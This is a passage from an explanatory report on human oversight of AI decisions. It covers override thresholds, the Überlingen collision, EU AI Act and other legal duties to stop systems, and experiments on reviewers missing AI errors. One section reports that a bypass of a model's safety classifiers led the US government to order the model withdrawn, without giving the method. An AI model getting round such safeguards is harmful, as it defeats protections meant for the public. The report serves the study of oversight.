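Accuracy alone would mislead a manager here. The overseer in the example and the one with better judgement both end up with 115 errors, an accuracy of 88.5 per cent, but one misses 20 of the system's errors and the other 5. The least suspicious overseer also has a far higher accuracy than the most suspicious one, although the two are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones and do almost the same harm, given how serious each kind of error is here.

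If all errors were equally bad, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 should hardly ever override this system. The best criterion would be about 1.9. In 1,000 outputs, the overseer would then fix about 6 errors and introduce about 3 new ones, reducing the total from 50 to 47. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people who take advice from an AI. A general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

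An overseer who both checks the output and decides the case needs two standards of evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy is to require less evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alert than when it hasn't. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent fraud rate, 25 per cent of flagged claims and 0.4 per cent of unflagged ones were fraudulent. If refusing an honest claim is as bad as paying a fraudulent one, an officer should refuse a flagged claim on evidence that is a little over 3 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. For an unflagged claim, the evidence would have to be about 230 times as common.

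People's criteria can shift without anyone noticing. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, some AI recommendations made people readier to say yes, lowering their criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, while d′ showed no significant difference between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. This suggests that hiring experts would improve judgement but not prevent the shift. However, the experiment measured how readily people said yes to a puzzle, not how readily they overrode the AI.

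### Grounds for an override

No overseer calculates d′ in the middle of a shift. In practice, the overseer needs to know which kinds of reason make an error likely enough to act on. There are four:

- The overseer has a relevant fact that the system did not have.
- The case falls outside the purpose for which the provider built the system.
- The system shows signs of malfunction.
- A legal or ethical consideration applies that the system cannot weigh.

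A new fact is the most common of these reasons to override an output and the easiest to misjudge. A landlord's letter that arrived after the model scored the claim is new, but a suspicious rent figure that the model has already used is not. An officer who counts that figure again makes the same mistake as the radiologists who treated the AI's reading as independent of their own.

For the second and third grounds, Gaube and colleagues list several cues: signs that the setting differs from the one the system was trained in, outputs that break the rules of the field, a change in the usual pattern of outputs, and conflict with a valid outside benchmark. These cues show that the system's usual accuracy no longer applies, but seldom that a particular output is wrong. If a hospital runs a child's X-ray through a tool built for adults, the radiologist has no reason to believe the result or its opposite,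 and should disregard it and read the image from scratch.

An overseer may have a legal or ethical ground for overriding an output even when the prediction is correct. A lender's model could correctly predict that applicants from one district miss more payments, but refusing an applicant for that reason would be unlawful discrimination. The cost threshold doesn't help here because it is based on the chance that an output is inaccurate, and the objection is to acting on the output even if it is accurate.

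When an overseer looks at the same evidence as the system and merely reaches a different conclusion, the disagreement is some evidence that the system is wrong, but often weaker evidence than it seems. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and an AI system 80 per cent. If there are only two possible answers and the radiologist and the AI make errors independently, only the AI is wrong in 12 per cent of cases and only the radiologist is wrong in 32 per cent. The AI is therefore wrong in about 27 per cent of their disagreements. The figure is lower if both tend to fail on the same difficult scans.

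Disagreement alone would therefore justify an override only if a missed error did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a bad override. That may well be true of a missed cancer, but probably not of most office decisions.

People also override for reasons unrelated to the case. According to In-Mind, they feel a need to contribute, especially when they are responsible for the final decision, and they underestimate the system's accuracy even after seeing the figures. One remedy is to have overseers record what they know that the system did not. An overseer who can't name anything could ask a colleague before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends something similar for work governed by written rules. When no rule is broken, it advises a person with doubts to raise them with whoever owns the decision, and it counts holding or cancelling the work as a false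 alarm. If recording the reason for an override took ten minutes, however, it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision warning system that tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend. TCAS is not an AI system in the modern sense, but a crew that receives its instructions faces the same choice as an overseer who receives an AI output, which is whether to follow or override it.

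The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute before the collision in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before impact, the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its pilots began to descend, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew obeyed. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

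The Tupolev's crew had an apparently good reason to override the advisory, which was an instruction from a controller with radar and responsibility for the whole airspace. But the controller did not know that TCAS had issued the Boeing an advisory to descend, and could not have seen the descent on radar until 20 seconds before impact. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. BFU considered the pilot's freedom to decide and concluded that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

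A wrong override was especially dangerous because the advisories to the two aircraft were coordinated. An officer who wrongly overrides a fraud flag loses the benefit of one correct output. The Tupolev's crew also made the Boeing's correct response part of the hazard, because that response depended on the Tupolev climbing. Obeying the advisory could be the better policy even if advisories were sometimes wrong.

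Blaming the crew alone would be unfair. The controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had also disabled a visual alert that would have given about two and a half minutes' warning. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International guidance allowed pilots to use their best judgement, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

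BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots be required to follow TCAS regardless of contrary instructions, and the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003. CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now in force in Britain, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The rule applies even in clear weather, but the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see from the cockpit.

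Pilots do not always follow the rule. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, describes a study of radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories. In another 58 per cent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction, and the rest could not be judged. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, so some pilots were responding late. Radar shows an aircraft's path but not the pilot's reasons, so the study could not determine how many crews deliberately overrode the system. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, which ran the study, said it was "not well placed" to determine whether safety had suffered.

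A near-ban on overrides suits TCAS because pilots have only seconds to act, the system has better data than they do, and another crew depends on their compliance. A benefits officer, by contrast, has time to check, has a file that may contain more than the model used, and endangers no one by overriding the flag.

### From rejecting outputs to withdrawing the system

An override corrects one case but does not fix the cause of the error. If the same fault keeps producing errors, the overseer will miss some of them. The deployer therefore needs to know when a run of overrides means it should stop using the system.

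The number of overrides is a poor guide to the system's error rate. In the 1,000-output example, the overseer overrode 125 outputs although the system was working as expected, and 95 of those overrides were mistakes. A deployer that counted every override as a system error would conclude that the error rate was 12.5 per cent, when it was 5 per cent. Someone has to check the overridden cases and count only the confirmed errors.

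Overseers can then compare the number of confirmed errors with the number expected. If a system with a 5 per cent error rate produces 100 outputs, about 5 will be wrong. By chance alone, ten or more will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and twelve or more less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Ten confirmed errors should prompt an investigation, and twelve are strong evidence that something has changed, provided that nobody chose those 100 outputs because they contained many errors. Since overseers miss some errors, the true number is probably higher.

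The pattern of errors matters as much as the total. If most of the errors concern one group, the deployer can stop using the system for that group and keep using it for the others. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, which is a step between the radiologist overriding one output and the clinical lead suspending the tool. A single error, such as attaching a report to the wrong patient, can also put every other report in doubt until someone finds the cause.

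Beyond such cases, the decision depends on what would replace the system. Suppose the error rate in the example triples to 15 per cent while the overseer's two rates stay the same. The overseer now misses 60 errors and wrongly overrides 85 correct outputs. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the harm rises from 295 units to 685. If staff working without the system would do 500 units of harm on the same cases, the system was worth keeping before the change but is now worth withdrawing. A deployer can make this comparison only if it knows how well its staff decide unaided, which is easiest to measure before the system is introduced.

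## When disregarding or halting a system is a legal duty, and who may order a stop

The law does not always oblige an overseer to override an output, or a deployer to withdraw a system, even when they have good reason to. Article 14(4)(d) and (e) require that an overseer be able to disregard an output or halt the system, but the article does not specify when the overseer must do either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt AI systems, cites the recital behind the article, which leaves the overseer to decide "if, when and how to intervene". An overseer could therefore accept every output for a year without that alone putting anyone in breach of Article 14.

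Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, because the article requires oversight to be effective, a provider has to do more than warn about automation bias. Proof that overseers followed the system uncritically could, they argue, count as proof that the provider failed. Such proof is hard to get because a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, and repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. A court would probably have to rely on an expert who examines records such as the time stamp on each decision.

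The right answer can also be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider states that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might find nothing unfair. The overseer must follow EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. A duty to set an output aside therefore usually comes from the law that governs the decision, such as discrimination law for a recruiter or benefits law for a welfare officer.

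### What the deployer must do

Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who forbids overrides, as some did in the Polish employment offices, would take away the required authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think "support" should cover the causes of automation bias that only the deployer controls, such as workload, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

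The same article requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system, even when staff use it as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale), without undue delay. The Act borrows the term "present a risk" from EU product law, which requires a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

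Suppose the system from the last section, which has an expected error rate of 5 per cent, scores benefit claims, and staff confirm twelve errors in 100 outputs. The office then has strong evidence that something has changed. If the extra errors are wrongful refusals, it probably also has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, and it must then suspend use even if nobody has found the cause. The Act makes no exception for a faulty system that still does better than staff working alone, though a deployer could argue that such a risk is "acceptable".

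This duty falls on the organisation. Article 26 gives the individual overseer no power to suspend anything, so an officer who notices the twelve errors depends on the deployer's own rules to get the service stopped. Perez adds that the deployer judges for itself whether the trigger has been met, and monitors the system using instructions the provider wrote. The Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks that the instructions leave out. A deployer can partly make up for this by checking random samples of its own cases, but Article 26 does not spell out such a check.

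Two narrower duties to stop in Article 26 require less judgement. If a high-risk system must be registered in the EU's database and a public authority finds that it is not, the authority must not use it. Police who use face recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or an administrative body whose binding decision a court can review. They do not need it when making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

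### What the provider and the authorities must do

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Unlike the deployer's duty, which depends on risk, this one depends on non-conformity. A system can conform to every requirement and still present a risk, in which case Article 82 lets the national authority require the operator to remove the risk. If a system breaches the Act, the authority can require correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days, and can impose its own restrictions if the operator does nothing.

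No public authority can use the stop button that Article 14 requires. The nearest equivalent is a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use. Perez describes the arrangement as a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The duty to disable a system can also fall on a firm that is unable to do so. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's obligations. The firm that built the system, and may still run its underlying model, must then give the new provider information and technical access, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system complies. A hospital group that rebrands a diagnostic tool could therefore have to disable a system that only its supplier can switch off.

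### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring an overseer to disregard an output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd and matching it to a database. According to the text on the European Commission's page, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

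If each checker catches 60 per cent of false matches and they err independently, adding a second checker cuts the share that gets through from 40 to 16 per cent. It also means more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly overrides 4 per cent of them, the pair loses nearly 8 per cent. But two people who look at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and if they always do, the second check adds nothing. The word "separately" matters because a second checker who has seen the first one's answer is less likely to be independent.

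The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Public bodies have obvious uses for face recognition in these fields, so national legislation could remove much of the rule's effect. When police search recorded footage, a weaker protection still applies under Article 26, which bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of the system's output.

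### When the duties start

None of these duties on deployers and providers applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
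| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing high-risk systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date above |

Under the last row, a company that buys hiring software in 2026 and never changes it significantly may stay outside these duties for as long as it uses the software. On Perez's reading, the authorities' powers under Articles 82 and 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the authorities probably have few occasions to use them until the high-risk rules apply.

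### A reviewer who cannot overturn the output

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider could not take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on a law-firm blog, quotes this wording. A second law firm's summary, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, explains that this is because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for.

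How people use an AI system may still help to show that it is exempt. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, so that a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. This could suggest that a reviewer who can overturn it would take the system out. The sentence that Data Protection Report quotes contains no such condition, so even a reviewer with that power does not automatically take a system out of the class, and one without it certainly does not.

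Classification is also separate from compliance. A high-risk system that gives the overseer no way to disregard or reverse its output would seem to fail Article 14(4)(d) outright. The draft guidelines do not settle that point because they deal only with classification. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements and obligations, and neither set will bind the courts.

### Tests of real human involvement in other laws

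Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Involving a human reviewer can take a decision outside this restriction, which gives organisations a reason to add one in name only. On a careless reading of Article 22, a clerk who signs every refusal without reading it would be enough to avoid the restriction. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as calling for a human in the loop, whereas they place the AI Act's overseer on the loop.

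The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Courts have taken a similar view. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so involving a bank employee afterwards does not necessarily stop the decision from counting as automated. In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic.

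Newer laws write the test into their text:

| Law | What counts as real involvement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined in the article; guidelines and courts look for authority, competence and actual review | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", judged partly by how far profiling produced the decision | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
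| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | In force since January 2026; businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Staff with the competence, training and authority to override | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law |

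These tests can give different results for the same reviewer, such as the benefits officer at the DWP. The officer reviews all the available information before refusing an advance, which looks like meaningful involvement under the British act, but isn't told that a model made the referral. The officer would have trouble qualifying under the wording of California's rules (which cover businesses, not a British department), because nobody can interpret an output without knowing it exists. A rule meant to prevent rubber-stamping could therefore discourage blind review, which is one of the better protections against automation bias.

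The British act is also more permissive about fully automated significant decisions. It allows them in most cases, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. From January 2027, Colorado will add a right to human review after an adverse decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as Perez points out.

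The Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms, gives overseers the most protection. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job, including for overriding decisions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that individual decisions have infringed workers' rights, the company must act to prevent a repeat, if appropriate by modifying the system or ceasing to use it. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority but gives them no comparable protection when they override a system.

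None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The legal test is whether the reviewer has the power, knowledge and information to change a decision, and a reviewer can have all three and still miss most errors.

### The duty to call off an attack

The law of armed conflict includes a duty to halt an attack in some circumstances. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those conducting an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The article applies whether a person or a machine picked the target, although it does not mention AI.

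Suppose a targeting system identifies a truck as a missile launcher, and the video feed then shows children climbing out of the back. An operator who can still call off the strike must not go ahead simply because of the system's confidence figure. The operator doesn't need proof that the system misidentified the truck, because the children's presence may make the expected harm excessive even if the truck is a launcher. The duty is to reconsider the whole attack, including whether the target was identified correctly.

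The phrase "becomes apparent" could let an operator avoid the duty to cancel an attack by never looking at the feed. Other parts of Article 57 limit this by requiring constant care to spare civilians and everything feasible to verify the target beforehand. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated its understanding that the duty to cancel extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that view, an operator with no abort control has no duty to abort, and responsibility shifts to whoever chose to launch a weapon that nobody could recall. Many ordinary shells and missiles can't be recalled either, so the protocol does not forbid such weapons as a class. But it makes the decision to launch more demanding when a system will choose among targets long after a human last looked.

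### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Article 57 sets out both a trigger and a duty to stop. Perez looked for something similar in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven, counting any public power to order a halt, private duty to carry one out, or obligation to build the capacity into the system. Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running elsewhere.

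Seven out of forty slightly understates how common binding stops are in law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that deal with much the same problem, and twelve are international instruments, technical standards or company frameworks. Of the remaining fifteen, seven contain a binding stop. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule under which the state suspends or restricts an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate. The figure of three is more informative, because even those three laws differ widely in who may act and when.

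| | Who may or must act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The overseer may stop the system | None stated |
| EU | The deployer must suspend its own use | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk when used as instructed |
| EU | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act |
| EU | The national authority may require corrective action, up to recall | A finding that the system breaches the Act, or presents a risk although it complies |
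| Korea | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | Need to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall | A serious incident |
| Vietnam | The competent state agency may require suspension or recall | A serious incident, "when necessary" |
| Vietnam, older systems only | The state authority may request suspension or termination | Its own finding of a risk of serious harm |

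Korea has the most direct power to order a stop. An agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown, so an agency could demand a shutdown that nobody had made possible. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government with no body in charge of it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't solve this, because the minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation.

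Perez judges that Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility most completely. The state can act without waiting for the company to fail. The law's weakness is that the authority can ordinarily act only after a serious incident. It can act on risk alone only against systems already running when the law took effect, and only during a transition of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

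In the EU, those using an AI system can act earliest because they need only a reason to suspect risk, but they are judging their own conduct and can stop only their own use. If one hospital suspends a faulty tool, another can keep using it unless the provider or the authority intervenes. The Commission can separately order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

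The United States has no comparable federal law. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, and to do so within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state's law lets the recipient of the report halt the model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government wanted to stop a model in June 2026, it used export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a limited number of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users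 by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. It cited national-security authorities but disclosed no specific finding and did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

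The government has a stronger case for acting quickly than for the procedure it used. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, an order that waits for proof of harm comes too late to prevent it, and officials may have reasons to keep what they know about a bypass secret. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, which suggests that the weakness was real but limited, and that it could be fixed within weeks. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

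Anthropic's objection to the legal basis is harder to answer. The order's terms did not fit the danger, since an American could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreigner. The order became a general halt only because of how the company identified its users. An executive order on AI security, issued a week earlier, created no power to halt a model and expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval before release. Without published evidence, outsiders could not judge whether the stop was justified or what Anthropic would have to show to get it lifted.

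A bill introduced in Congress that July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would supply some of the missing procedure. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to throttle, suspend or shut down a model. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days, and then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. The bill had not become law by October, and it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. The Secretary could also act only after a defined incident had occurred. In the Fable 5 case, the government had made public only a demonstrated bypass with no known harm, which would probably not have been enough for an order.

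## Whether reviewers catch AI errors: experiments and override records

The laws in the last section concern whether a reviewer is able to correct an output. Researchers have tested whether reviewers actually correct wrong outputs, often by planting errors and comparing what people do with and without them.

The usual baseline is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the pair did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. As systems improve, more overseers work with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

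The average was less negative for the newest studies in the pool, from 2022 and 2023, which showed no clear effect in either direction. We also can't tell from the average whether people caught errors, because a human-AI pair can lose accuracy by missing wrong outputs or by overriding correct ones. Several later experiments report these two mistakes separately.

### Checking answers in unfamiliar fields

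In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 British freelancers judged answers on subjects most of them knew little about. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, saw which one GPT-4 had chosen, spent about 20 minutes on online research and then gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

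GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. People with the research questions answered 73 per cent correctly and people without them 74 per cent, so accepting every answer without doing any research would have been about as accurate. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right.

Participants' notes suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and took this as confirmation. One reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is weak evidence that the AI is right if the person would probably have missed a contradiction anyway. Suppose a layperson finds contrary evidence for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Finding none should then lower the chance that the answer is wrong only from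 25 to about 22 per cent. The research questions did little to help, since experts thought only 39 per cent of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with a language model before answering questions. The model alone scored 75 per cent. The half of the participants who only chatted with it scored 69 per cent. The other half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score. But the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which few aids in this literature have done.

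These results are more pessimistic than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suspect that people gave the answers they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People can outperform the model this way without spotting a flaw in its reasoning, but they lose that advantage once the model can answer every question they can. The reanalysis doesn't settle the matter, because longer conversations may also be a sign of harder questions.

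Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment with GPT-5-mini, a newer model. Its correct suggestions helped people significantly, but its incorrect ones did not (see the section on reading outputs). Participants also tended to anchor on the first of its two suggestions, even when the second was correct.

Even before any such influence, these people knew the right answer for fewer than three in ten of the AI's errors, which limited what they could have caught. The AI was wrong on about 31 per cent of the questions, but those that it got wrong and unaided people got right made up only 8.9 per cent of all the questions. People were good at tasks such as noticing manipulation in a conversation or the signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. They were all laypeople, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

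### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock (for the hiring version) or decided how much of a loan to pay back (for the lending version). The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

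One group of 460 participants decided without AI. A second group of 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" AI that considered both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

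The discriminatory system did harm even though people mostly ignored it. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI that tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Italian applicants were also disadvantaged under the generic AI. A weak influence in the same direction on thousands of decisions was enough to change who got the job or the loan.

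EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an early summary, attributed the overriding to the professionals' own prejudices. The full results only partly support this. People who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but to about the same degree in all three groups, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of their preferences.

Thirteen of the participants volunteered for interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, and doubted that it could grade an interview. They complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

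Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, and the experiment left out much of real hiring. Participants saw six attributes in a table, never met the applicant and had a few euros at stake. The experiment also measured discrimination across many choices, so it doesn't show which recommendations a participant should have rejected. A recruiter who sees one pair of applicants at a time can't tell which ones to reject either. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

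### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested reviewers on an error designed to be easy to see. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

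They then measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's own mark and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Error in the mark | Deserved mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The widely reported figure of 22 per cent is adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as subject, region and experience. With that adjustment, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, which is 22 per cent of 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. Under both labels, teachers removed roughly half of the error.

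For the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But teachers left more error uncorrected in the lenient mark than in the harsh one, whoever had supposedly given it, perhaps because they disliked taking a student from 5 down to 2.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that people defer to an AI only when it is strict because they read strictness as competence. Teachers who rated the grader's ability higher did leave more of the harsh error in place. But they gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

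Most teachers rated AI below a human colleague and didn't want to use it for grading, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. It was not clear among other teachers, and the differences between the groups are uncertain.

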